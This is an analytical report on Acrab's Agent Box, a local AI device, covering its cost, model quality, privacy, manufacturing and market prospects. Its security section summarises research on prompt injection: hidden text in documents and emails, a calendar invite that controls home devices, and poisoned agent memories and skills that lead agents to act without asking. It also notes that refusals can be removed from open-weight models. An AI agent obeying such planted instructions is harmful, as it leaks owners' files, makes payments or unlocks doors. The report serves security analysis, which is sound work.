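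Acrab's phrase "token anxiety" fits people who use the most expensive closed models, but most of what they would save by switching to a box comes from using a cheaper model. If a closed model cost 20 times as much as the model in the example, even the light user would pay about $1,250 a year at full price, and a $1,000 box would pay for itself in about 10 months. The box can't run that closed model, though, and someone satisfied with a smaller open-weight model could rent it from a cloud company for $63 a year, saving about $1,190. Buying the hardware adds little to that saving unless the owner uses it heavily.

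Many people also pay a flat monthly fee for an AI service, so they have no token fees to save. If a $1,000 box replaces a $20-a-month subscription, it takes about four and a half years to pay for itself, including the cost of electricity. The subscription may limit usage, but it usually includes much better models than the box can run.

### What the owner gives up in quality

An open-weight model gives equally good answers on a desktop device and in a data centre if both run it at the same precision. Heavy quantization can make the local copy somewhat worse, but the bigger difference is that a desktop device can only run models that fit in its memory.

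The best models are too large for a small machine, unavailable for download, or both. Qwen3.8, the 2.4-trillion-parameter model that NVIDIA described in August, would need 1,200 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, or ten 128-gigabyte machines. Up to four of H3C's version of the DGX Spark can work together, which Mujtaba reports is enough to run a 480-billion-parameter coding model at 4 bits. Four DGX Sparks now cost $28,000. Acrab's promise of "state-of-the-art AI models at this scale" is therefore accurate only with the qualifier "at this scale", because a 100-billion-parameter model can be the best of its size and still be well behind the best models in the cloud.

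Machines already on sale give a better idea of what owners run. Ghost installs Qwen-3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.8-Next on the Core. The first two have fewer than a third of the parameters Acrab is aiming for. Small models have improved quickly, and a recent one can beat a much larger model from a year or two earlier. But the largest models have improved too, and they remain better at hard reasoning and at remembering obscure facts. An agent can partly make up for missing facts by searching the web or the owner's files, but it has fewer ways to make up for weak reasoning.

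Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake in 78 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time does so in 36 per cent. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but they show why a model that seems almost as good in a chat can be much worse as an agent.

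Mistakes can easily cost more than tokens. If the local model makes a mistake that takes its owner ten minutes to fix, and the owner values an hour at $30, the mistake costs $5, enough to pay for 29 of the cloud tasks in the example even at full price. The best cloud model is usually cheaper for large programming projects, difficult research or a contract where a missed clause would be expensive.

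A local model suits simpler jobs, such as sorting files, summarising a document, filling in a form or turning a spoken request into a command for a household device, because the largest models can't do them much better. Most of Acrab's demonstrations, as Udinmwen described them, were of this kind. Voice commands started a robotic vacuum cleaner and controlled lights, air conditioners and locks. In the most ambitious demonstration, the system created a 3D model from a spoken request and printed it.

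Both Acrab and Tiiny AI expect their customers to combine local and cloud AI. Tiiny AI describes routine agent tasks running locally, with the cloud "used selectively when needed". This is sensible, but it reduces the savings. If the heavy user with the discount sent half of the tasks to the cloud, a $1,000 box would take about two years to pay for itself instead of one. The system also has to identify which tasks are too hard for the local model, and a weak model may judge this poorly. If the local model tries a task first and fails, the user waits for both answers.

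### Reasons to buy one that do not depend on price

A local model keeps working without an internet connection, although functions such as web search would stop. This is useful on a ship, at a remote building site or in a car that passes through tunnels, but matters little in an office with reliable broadband. A warehouse robot would be of little use if it had to stop whenever its connection dropped.

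The owner also decides when the model changes. A cloud company can withdraw a model or replace it with a version that behaves differently, even if a customer has spent months testing the old one. A clinic or factory that runs downloaded parameters can keep the exact version it approved. The machine can also keep working after its maker closes, if the maker plans for that. Ghost's founder, Zain Javaid, told TechRadar that the Core would do so because all of its source code and model parameters are on the device. Acrab, a young company, has made no similar promise about Agent Box, its first product.

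Speed is a weaker reason to run AI locally than Acrab suggests. Local processing avoids the trip to a data centre, but the trip typically takes a fraction of a second, while GΞLIX 1 needs about seven seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt. When the prompt is long, a data centre's faster chips can easily save more time than the trip takes. The local machine is better for short requests, such as turning off a light, and for robots and cars, where even a brief delay can be dangerous.

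Some buyers will also pay extra to keep medical records, client files or recordings from their homes off other companies' servers. For them, the relevant comparison is with other local machines. A 128-gigabyte Agent Box at $2,100 would be attractive next to a $3,299 Ryzen computer if its software worked as well.

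## The agent software, privacy and security

Buyers who want to keep their records off other companies' servers will depend on Agent Box's software as much as on its chip. The chip lets a model run at home, but the software determines which files the agent can open, what it remembers and what it sends elsewhere. Acrab has described the software only in outline.

### The layers Acrab supplies

In July Acrab listed several layers between the chip and the user. The lowest is the runtime, a program that loads the model and divides its work among the CPU, GPU and NPU. Developers also get tools, which would normally include one that converts downloaded models into a form the chip can run.

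The layer above these is "agent operating system capabilities", which Acrab does not define. An ordinary operating system starts programs and controls which files and devices each one can use, and an agent operating system would presumably do the same for agents. If so, this layer is the natural place to block actions an agent's owner has not allowed.

Persistent memory lets an agent recall preferences and earlier tasks after a conversation ends. Acrab has not explained how its version works. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, keeps its memory in text files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw loads these files into the model's prompt at the start of every session, and that the agent edits them as it learns. The model's parameters stay the same. If Agent Box works this way, it will have more text to read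 before each answer as its memory grows.

The orchestration layer interprets a goal, breaks it into steps and coordinates the agents, programs and devices that carry them out. Acrab also supplies example applications.

### From a spoken request to a 3D print

Neither Acrab's launch release nor Udinmwen explains how Acrab's demonstration system turned a voice command into a 3D print, but OpenClaw's design suggests how it might have worked. When a user sends OpenClaw a message, a program called the gateway collects the chat history, the agent's skills (add-on abilities) and the list of permitted tools, then calls the model, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). The table combines that design with what Acrab has shown.

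| Step | Documented by Acrab or in press coverage | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user speaks | The system accepts voice commands | A speech model turns the sound into text |
| 2. Software prepares the prompt | The system has persistent memory | It adds relevant memories and a list of tools to the request |
| 3. The model plans the job | The orchestration layer breaks goals into steps | The steps are to create a shape, prepare it and print it |
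| 4. A program creates the shape | The demonstration produced a 3D model | A second AI model generates it, on the box or in the cloud |
| 5. A program prepares the file | Nothing | Ordinary software cuts the shape into layers and plans the printer's movements |
| 6. The printer starts | The demonstration printed the model | The box sends the file over the local network |
| 7. The agent finishes | Nothing | It reports the result and may save a memory |

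The fourth step raises a privacy question because some 3D generators are cloud services. If the demonstration used one, it sent the user's description to a remote server.

Controlling household devices needs less software but more judgement. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested agents with Home Assistant, a free home-automation program. Starting a robotic vacuum cleaner is easy, but a house may have several, and the agent has to find the right one. In the original tests of an existing benchmark, the best model succeeded only 38 per cent of the time on the hardest requests, which involve several devices at once.

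Home Assistant normally gives a language model access only to devices the owner has exposed to it, and not to administrative functions. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used a broader interface to give the agents more autonomy. Acrab also has to decide how much access to give its agent, since broader access makes the agent more useful but less safe.

### Does data stay private if it stays on the device?

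Acrab says that users' data and memories "remain private and stored locally on the device". Running the model locally protects users' privacy because no model provider receives their prompts. A provider therefore can't keep the prompts, train on them, let employees read them, lose them in a breach or be ordered by a court to hand them over.

Storing data on the device does not stop the agent from sending it out. If the agent searches the web for a rare disease, the search company learns that the user is interested in it. An agent with access to email can attach the wrong file. Many vacuum cleaners and door locks also take commands through their makers' servers, so those companies may learn when someone is at home even if the language model runs entirely on the device.

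Developers can also have the box send a task to the cloud, and Acrab's launch release doesn't mention a warning for the owner or a switch to turn this off. A single request could reveal a lot, because it usually includes the whole conversation, with any files the agent has read. In the November release that LiveNews.co.nz carried, Acrab described its robotics project more modestly, as "reducing reliance on cloud processing and off-device data transfer".

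Theft is a bigger problem for a box that stores everything locally than for a computer that only connects to a cloud service. Encrypting the storage drive would help. Tiiny AI advertises "bank-level encryption" for the Pocket Lab's memory, but the phrase has no fixed technical meaning. Acrab's July, August and November releases do not mention encryption. Encryption is also harder to use well on an always-on device, because after a power cut either someone has to enter a password or the box has to unlock itself, which could also let a thief start it.

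Owners can also expose a local agent to the internet by mistake. OpenClaw's gateway should accept connections only from the same computer. But *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of which attackers could take over by known methods. Some owners had opened the connection deliberately, while others had misconfigured the software. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes incidents in which an attacker who obtained an access token, a digital key, could control the agent completely and run any program on the computer. A finished product like Agent Box could avoid many of these mistakes with safe default settings, since its owner would not have to install the software.

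### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online PDF that makes an email assistant delete its user's messages. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the PDF's text as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions, but this training sometimes fails.

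Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which an agent working for a user encountered planted text meant to make it use a tool unrelated to its task. A group of AI agents wrote the attacks and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted every attempt in only one scenario. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon did so in 66.

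This looks bad for a box that can run only open-weight models, but Google's older Gemini 3.6 Flash also resisted in just one scenario. The planted actions were harmless by design, and a model might be more suspicious of a request to send away a password. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) also reports a stark gap between open-weight and leading closed models, though the most vulnerable model it covers, Qwen3-4B, is far smaller than the ones Acrab has in mind.

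Other tests give much lower success rates. In a public competition, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3 per cent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent, depending on the model. These are rates per attempt, which explains much of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 320 attempts would have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

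A newer or larger model is not always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average, but the rate was 26.3 per cent for GPT-5 and 8.4 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Attacks can also disrupt the user's task. Gemma-3-27B-IT, an earlier relative of the model in Acrab's speed test, completed 72.5 per cent of its tasks without an attack and 60.2 per cent under attack.

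A successful attack on an agent that controls devices can have physical effects. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how text in a calendar invitation made Google's Gemini assistant switch on a boiler and open windows. The researchers rated the consequences as minor because the user could easily reverse them. But Acrab's demonstrations included smart locks, and a burglar might enter through an unlocked door before anyone noticed. Gemini is a cloud service, so this danger is not specific to local agents.

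### What tests on OpenClaw found

Memory makes prompt injection worse because one successful attack can influence the agent for months. Wang and colleagues tested this on a copy of OpenClaw running on a Mac Mini, with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They designed 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger, and ran 88 cases on each of four models. They used their own accounts and Stripe's test mode. In most cases they first tampered with what the agent had stored, then started a new session and made an ordinary-looking request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

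| What the researchers tampered with | Success rate, average of four models | Success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 (most resistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6% | 10.0% |
| Remembered facts and habits | 74.4% | 44.2% |
| Owner's profile and the agent's rules | 64.3% | 33.1% |
| Skills | 68.3% | 55.4% |

A false memory makes a strange request look routine. The agent normally asked before refunding a large group of customers, but it stopped asking once its memory described such refunds as routine.

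The researchers delivered the false information through the owner's chat channel, so their results show how much damage tampering can do, but not how easily a stranger could tamper. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what a stranger can do with a single email. To succeed, the email had to plant a false memory, keep the agent's reply from revealing it, and change the agent's behaviour in a later session. This worked in 87.5 per cent of 56 test cases with OpenClaw and GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 per cent with a different agent program and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

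Such an email is more likely to go unnoticed when the agent is always on. OpenClaw can check an inbox on a schedule while the owner is away and notify them only if it finds something urgent. Few owners read its memory files, which do not appear in the chat.

Both studies used cloud models but ran the agent and kept its memory on a local machine, which did not protect the memory. Moving the model onto the same machine would not fix this. The percentages do not carry over to Agent Box, however, because Acrab has its own agent software. *ClawSafety* (2026), which presents 120 test scenarios, concludes that safety depends on the model, the agent software and the tools together.

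The obvious defence is to make the agent wait for approval before it changes its memory. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 per cent. But the agent also accepted no more than 13.2 per cent of legitimate changes with any model. This is a particular problem for Acrab, which promises that Agent Box will become more capable and personal as its memories accumulate.

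Attackers can also get in through add-on skills, which can contain programs that run without the model inspecting them. The number of skills in OpenClaw's public registry nearly doubled between March and July 2026, according to *After the Party* (2026). The security scanners in that study caught between 22 and 61 per cent of harmful skills. Acrab would face the same problem if it let outside developers distribute skills for its platform.

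### Running AI without a provider

A cloud provider can see what users ask, change the rules or close an account, sometimes by mistake. The owner of a local model avoids these risks. A lawyer can work on a confidential case, and a journalist can search leaked documents, without having to ask what a provider keeps. Conversations are also not kept in one central store, so a hacker has to break into each box separately to steal them.

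But a provider that sees many users can also protect them. If the same malicious email reaches thousands of accounts, the provider can spot the pattern and block it for everyone, while the owner of one box sees only one email. Google runs defences of this kind outside its models, but Kurakin and colleagues switched those defences off for their main tests. In a smaller test with the defences on, their attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. That test used different scenarios, a weaker attacker and only 25 attempts per scenario, so it doesn't show how much the defences helped.

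Providers can also look for customers who use a model for fraud or to write malware, and cut them off. Nobody does this for a model that runs on a person's own device, and the owner can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Agent Box would probably add little to this risk, because anyone with a suitable computer can already download the same models, though it might make them easier to use.

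Withdrawing a faulty model is also harder. A cloud company can replace it for every customer in an afternoon, but people who downloaded it have to hear about the problem and install a new version, and some will not. The same applies to the agent software around the model. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. The count partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, but attackers could still use each flaw on any computer whose owner had not updated.

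Acrab could do part of the provider's job by automatically sending updates and new attack filters to every box, without seeing any prompts. Owners would then have to trust Acrab, because the company, or anyone who broke into its update system, could use updates to change what the boxes do.

### What Acrab has published about security

Acrab's releases from July, August and November don't mention permissions, security updates or security testing. The August release refers only to "intelligent software orchestration". Agent Box is not yet on sale, and Acrab may cover these subjects in technical documents for its partners. Until it publishes those details, its privacy claim covers where the data is stored but not who or what can access it.

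Permissions could prevent much of the harm that Wang and colleagues measured. An agent that asked its owner before unlocking a door, paying a bill or sending a file would have passed their test. Frequent requests would make the assistant less useful, especially at night or when the owner is out, so Acrab would have to decide which actions are serious enough to need approval. Rules that ordinary software enforces are safer than rules written into the prompt, because planted text can't override them.

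The promise of updates may be harder to keep. If Agent Box is mainly a reference design, most owners will buy a storage box, car or robot from another manufacturer. Acrab could fix a flaw in its software within days, but those owners would have to wait for the manufacturer to test and release the fix, and a small manufacturer may stop releasing fixes after a year or two.

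## From a first chip to revenue: manufacturing, customers and competition

Acrab wrote in June that it was already moving toward mass production of GΞLIX 1, which other companies would build into their products. By early December, it had still not named a manufacturer or a buyer.

### The steps from design to product

Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, divide the making of a chip into thirteen steps that take several years. For a company without its own factory, the main ones are:

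1. Design. Engineers decide what the chip should do and describe its circuits in code.
2. Licensed components. Only about 20 to 30 per cent of the code for most modern SoCs is original. The company licenses the rest as finished blocks, such as Arm's CPU cores or a memory controller.
3. Verification. Engineers simulate the chip to find mistakes before anyone makes it, which can take up to 70 per cent of the total effort.
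4. Tape-out. The company sends the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry uses the layout to produce masks, the stencils for printing circuits onto silicon wafers.
5. Test chips. The first wafers take three to four months. Engineers test the chips on circuit boards, and they usually have to correct the design and order new masks.
6. Qualification. The company runs chips under heat and electrical stress to check that they last, while device makers try samples in their own hardware.
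7. Volume production. The foundry makes the chip in quantity for device makers that have chosen it.

The work up to tape-out typically takes 18 months, according to Bhaskar Kakani, founder of a chip-design services company, in an interview for The New Indian Express' *BITSILICA*. Going from tape-out to production at scale takes another 6 to 12 months on average, according to Mint's *India's startups are cracking chip design. Now they need buyers*.

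On that schedule, a company that began designing in January 2024 could have been ready for volume production between January and July 2026. One that began in December 2024 would be ready between December 2026 and June 2027. Acrab's June statement about mass production therefore fits a start early in 2024. If the speed measurement Acrab published in July came from a real chip and not a simulation, the tape-out probably happened by April.

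Corrections can add years to a chip's development. Intel was testing the first chips of its Ice Lake server processor in late 2018 but did not launch it until April 2021, after many revisions, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022). Ice Lake is an extreme case, but Acrab has not disclosed how many versions of GΞLIX 1 it has made or whether the one it showed in July is final.

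### What a 5-nanometre chip costs

The best-known estimates of chip development costs come from the consulting firm IBS. In 2018 it estimated that a 5-nanometre chip would cost $542 million to develop, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* gives a later IBS figure of $416 million, which it describes as a maximum.

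Few companies pay that much. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* points out that IBS assumes a fairly large chip from a company that has no existing components and develops everything itself. IBS has also cut its estimates as manufacturing processes matured, lowering its figure for 14- and 16-nanometre chips from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018. Semiconductor Engineering calculated that a similar reduction would put a 5-nanometre chip at about $280 million.

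The sums start-ups have raised are another guide. Innovium, which designed chips for data-centre networks, built its first one with $150 million, although probably on an older and cheaper process.

| Estimate of development cost | Amount | Share that $130 million covers | Share that $480 million covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBS, 2018 | $542 million | 24% | 89% |
| IBS, later figure | $416 million | 31% | 115% |
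| IBS figure with Semiconductor Engineering's discount | $280 million | 46% | 171% |
| Innovium's first chip | $150 million | 87% | 320% |

Acrab's total funding would therefore have covered GΞLIX 1 by every estimate except the highest. The Series B alone would not pay for developing another chip from scratch, but Acrab can reuse much of the first design in its next chip. It also saves money by licensing Arm's CPU cores.

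Acrab will find it harder to save on software. In IBS's estimate of $725 million for a 2-nanometre chip, software accounts for $314 million, twice as much as verification. Acrab is writing a runtime, developer tools and an agent system, and most of these need continued work after the chip is finished.

The $130 million also has to cover production. A 5-nanometre wafer from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC cost about $17,000 in 2020, according to CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. eeNews Europe's *5nm wafer costs double says AI chip report* puts the cost per chip at $238 for manufacturing and $80 for packaging and testing. At $318 each, 100,000 chips would cost about $32 million.

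The $238 figure implies a very large chip, with only about 71 to a wafer. Acrab has not disclosed the size of GΞLIX 1, and a smaller chip would cost much less. But if Acrab also built 100,000 Agent Boxes itself, 64 gigabytes of memory for each would add about $77 million at 2026 prices. Chips and memory together would then use more than four-fifths of the Series B before Acrab sold any boxes.

A serious design mistake would also be expensive. One set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Wong and colleagues. If a set cost $30 million, replacing every mask twice would use almost half of the $130 million. Many corrections cost less because they need only some new masks.

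To recover its development costs, Acrab has to sell this many chips:

chips needed = development cost ÷ (selling price − cost of making each chip)

If development cost $280 million, and Acrab sold chips for $400 that cost $200 to make, it would need to sell 1.4 million of them to recover the development cost. An edge chip needs large customers to reach that kind of volume. The $400 and $200 figures are hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out sales and support salaries.

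### Who could make GΞLIX 1

Acrab has said that its chip uses a 5-nanometre process but has not named the foundry. The main foundries for advanced chips are TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, according to The Business Times' *What’s stopping Asia’s chipmakers from taking on Nvidia*. Start-ups have used both companies' 5-nanometre processes.

Having the money to manufacture a chip does not guarantee production capacity. Chan Yip Pang, an executive director at Vertex Ventures, told the newspaper that capacity at TSMC is typically not easy to get. Vertex funds back Acrab, but he was speaking about start-ups in general. TSMC responded that it has staff who help new customers bring designs into production.

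Acrab avoids two other shortages because GΞLIX 1 uses LPDDR5X memory. AI chips for data centres usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and special packaging to connect it to the processor, and both are scarce. LPDDR5X has become expensive, but Acrab does not have to persuade one of the three big HBM suppliers to take it on as a customer.

It is less clear whether SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make a comparable chip. In 2025 TechInsights' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Economics* reported that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process to make a Huawei laptop processor that was rumoured to be a 5-nanometre chip. A laboratory could check GΞLIX 1's manufacturing process in the same way once it can buy the chip.

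US export rules can affect an order even when the designer and the foundry are both outside the United States, because foundries depend on American equipment and software. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring foundries to presume that a logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process was a controlled AI chip for data centres. A designer could overcome this presumption by having approved status, or by having the foundry or an approved packaging company confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

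The US government changes these rules often, so a designer has to check the version in force when it places an order. Outsiders can't tell how the rules affect GΞLIX 1 because Acrab has not published the chip's transistor count or named the companies that make and package it.

### From "mass production" to a memorandum

Acrab made its strongest statement about customers in June, when it called GΞLIX "validated" in demanding real-world deployments. This wording suggests a trial at a customer's site, although chip engineers also use "validation" for their own tests on finished chips. Acrab did not describe the trial or its results. The same statement mentioned "first industry adoption", which implies that at least one customer was close to using the chip.

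In August Acrab wrote of "visible paths to industrial deployments" and of revenue by the end of the year. A visible path is further from a sale than the adoption Acrab had described in June as already under way, and the August statement did not confirm that this adoption had gone ahead. Acrab may have been describing additional customers, or just using looser language for investors.

ModigenceVision was the first partner Acrab named, in November. Acrab (2026) reported that, under their memorandum, the two companies plan to put GΞLIX 1 into ModigenceVision's products, including its MARU vision system, and to refer customers to each other.

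GΞLIX 1 would have to replace MARU's existing processor or become an additional option. The aim would be to run larger AI models on the robot itself. Kim Dae-hee, ModigenceVision's chief executive, said that many of the mistakes robots make on site come from misreading their surroundings. A larger model might recognise an unfamiliar object that a smaller one would miss, but it would also respond more slowly. A test could show whether the delay would cancel out the benefit for a moving robot.

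Acrab announced no quantity, price or delivery date for ModigenceVision. An order sets all three, and the buyer owes money when the goods arrive. A memorandum of understanding normally records what two companies hope to do, and either can usually withdraw without paying anything.

Other companies have reported stronger commitments. According to Mint, AGNIT, an Indian start-up that makes radar and telecom chips, has five trials that customers are paying for and expects at least two to become long-term contracts within 9 to 12 months. If ModigenceVision began a paid trial in December 2026 and followed the same schedule, a contract would come between September and December 2027.

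Pre-orders are usually a better sign of demand than trials, but their value depends on the terms. Reuters' *Tsavorite secures over $100 million in pre-orders for AI chips* (2025) describes orders from businesses and cloud providers for a chip that combines a CPU, a GPU and memory. Tiiny AI, by contrast, let people reserve a lower price for its Pocket Lab with a deposit of $9.90. Acrab has not yet reported receiving any money from buyers, even in deposits this small.

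No report of a named customer, a shipment or any revenue had appeared by 5 December. Acrab is a private company and may have unannounced sales, since device makers often keep their suppliers secret until they launch a product.

### Four markets and their suppliers

Acrab said in July that it was aiming at network storage, PCs, vehicles and robots. How long a chip supplier waits for sales differs between these markets. The table gives rough estimates of the wait from when a manufacturer chooses the chip, which excludes the testing and negotiation beforehand.

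| Market | Likely wait for first sales | Established suppliers include |
|---|---|---|
| PCs and desktop AI computers | 6–12 months | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm |
| Network storage | 6–12 months | Intel, AMD |
| Robots | 1–2 years | NVIDIA, Qualcomm |
| Cars | 1–3 years | Qualcomm, NVIDIA |

PCs offer one of the quickest routes to revenue, but competing machines are already on sale. In October 2025, GIGABYTE began selling a desktop with NVIDIA's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark (GIGABYTE, 2025). AMD announced chips that it says can run models with 300 billion parameters, and ProductNation reported that ASUS, HP and Lenovo would sell computers with them from the third quarter of 2026. These manufacturers already know NVIDIA's and AMD's software, and can expect both companies to supply parts for years.

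A less familiar supplier can still win a large customer. In June, Lenovo announced a small AI computer with an Arm chip from Cixin (Brecher, 2026, *Lenovo unveils mini PC with ARM chip and over 8,000 AI skills*). It was due to go on sale in China less than two weeks later for 2,999 yuan ($440). Cixin could therefore point to a named product, a price and a sale date as public evidence of adoption, all of which Acrab lacks. But Lenovo's machine has only 8 gigabytes of memory, and a manufacturer that wanted to run 100-billion-parameter models on GΞLIX 1 would have to sell a far more expensive product.

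Network storage boxes suit a private assistant because they are always on and already hold their owners' files. But a basic box needs little computing power or memory, so adding enough of both to run a large model could make it several times as expensive. Acrab would probably have to start with the most expensive boxes, which sell in smaller numbers.

In robotics, Acrab also competes with simpler chips. OptoML, also headquartered in Singapore, is working with manufacturers including India's Murugappa Group to test a chip for cameras, drones and robots, according to The Business Times. The chip uses a 12-nanometre process, which is generally cheaper and easier to get than a 5-nanometre one. A robot that only finds boxes on a shelf doesn't need a 100-billion-parameter model, so Acrab has to find robot makers whose machines work noticeably better with one.

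Cars take the longest, because carmakers plan models years ahead and test parts for safety and reliability. ECARX (2026), which supplies computers to carmakers, showed a sample with a Qualcomm chip in January 2026 and expected production to begin in 2027. Valens Semiconductor (2026) announced the same month that a carmaker had chosen its connection chips for vehicles due to enter production in 2027. On a similar schedule, a carmaker that chose GΞLIX 1 in December 2026 would start building cars with it in late 2027 or 2028. But once chosen, a supplier can usually count on orders for as long as the model stays in production.

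Any revenue Acrab earned in 2026 probably came from storage boxes, PCs, sample chips or paid trials. Sales of chips for cars are possible only if a carmaker chose the chip much earlier, perhaps in the deployment that Acrab mentioned in June.

### How other chip start-ups have fared

DeepX, a South Korean start-up that designs edge AI chips, made test versions of its chips on three Samsung processes, including 5 nanometres. It saved money by using shared wafers, which spread the cost of the masks across several designs. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepX, Mass Production of First-Generation On-Device AI Semiconductor Product 'DX-M1'* reported in 2024 that DeepX had given chips and software to more than 120 companies. Over 20 of them were developing products for mass production, and DeepX expected to work on production with about 10. At that rate, Acrab would need about a dozen companies to test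 GΞLIX 1 for each one that reached mass production.

Axelera, the Dutch company behind the Europa chip, shipped its first chip, Metis, to customers just 8 months after tape-out and 25 months after the company's launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Acrab reaches the same age between February 2026 and January 2027, depending on when in 2024 it started, so it is not unusually late. Axelera aimed Metis at computer vision, where models are small and customers such as camera makers already know what they need. Acrab's customers still have to work out what they would do with a large model in a storage box or a robot.

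FuriosaAI, a South Korean company that makes chips for data centres, needed much longer. It started in 2017 and began mass production of its current chip, on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, in January 2026. By then it was talking to customers while the engineering work continued, and The Business Times lists Samsung and LG among those that have received its products. FuriosaAI has raised $246 million, about half as much as Acrab, and plans to make 20,000 chips in 2026. If it sold them all at an estimated $10,000 each, it would bring in $200 million. Acrab would have to sell 500,000 chips at the hypothetical price of $400 to match that.

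Innovium's investors did well. Semiconductor Engineering reported that the company raised $402 million over ten rounds and sold to Marvell, a larger chip company, for $1 billion in 2021, with $145 million still in the bank. By then it had reached its third generation of chips. A company that spends all its money on its first chip can't get that far, because customers want to know that a better version will follow.

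Untether AI, a Canadian start-up, closed in June 2025 after raising more than $150 million for its inference chips. AMD hired engineers from the company, and Untether stopped supporting its chips and software. A device maker considering GΞLIX 1 has to allow for the same risk, since it might need spare chips and security fixes for ten years. Acrab's large funding total reduces that risk, as long as the company doesn't spend most of the money before sales begin.

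### Raising more money after the fall in chip shares

Chip shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, two months after Acrab announced its Series B. The fall could make Acrab's next round harder to raise, though it does not take away money the company has already received. Investors often value a start-up by comparing it with similar listed companies, so when those companies' shares fall, investors usually offer less for the start-up's shares too. They also worry more about getting their money back, because it becomes harder to list a chip company or sell it for a high price.

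Acrab has not disclosed its spending, so it is unclear how soon it will need more money. If it spends $12 million to $20 million a month, the rate at which it raised money before June, the $130 million would last 6 to 11 months from August, until between February and July 2027. Any money left from the earlier $350 million would extend this period, and large production orders would shorten it.

A contract with ModigenceVision or a carmaker may not bring in much money before late 2027, so Acrab may have to raise its next round based on orders instead of revenue. A binding order from a well-known manufacturer would give new investors a reason to pay a good price even in a weak market.
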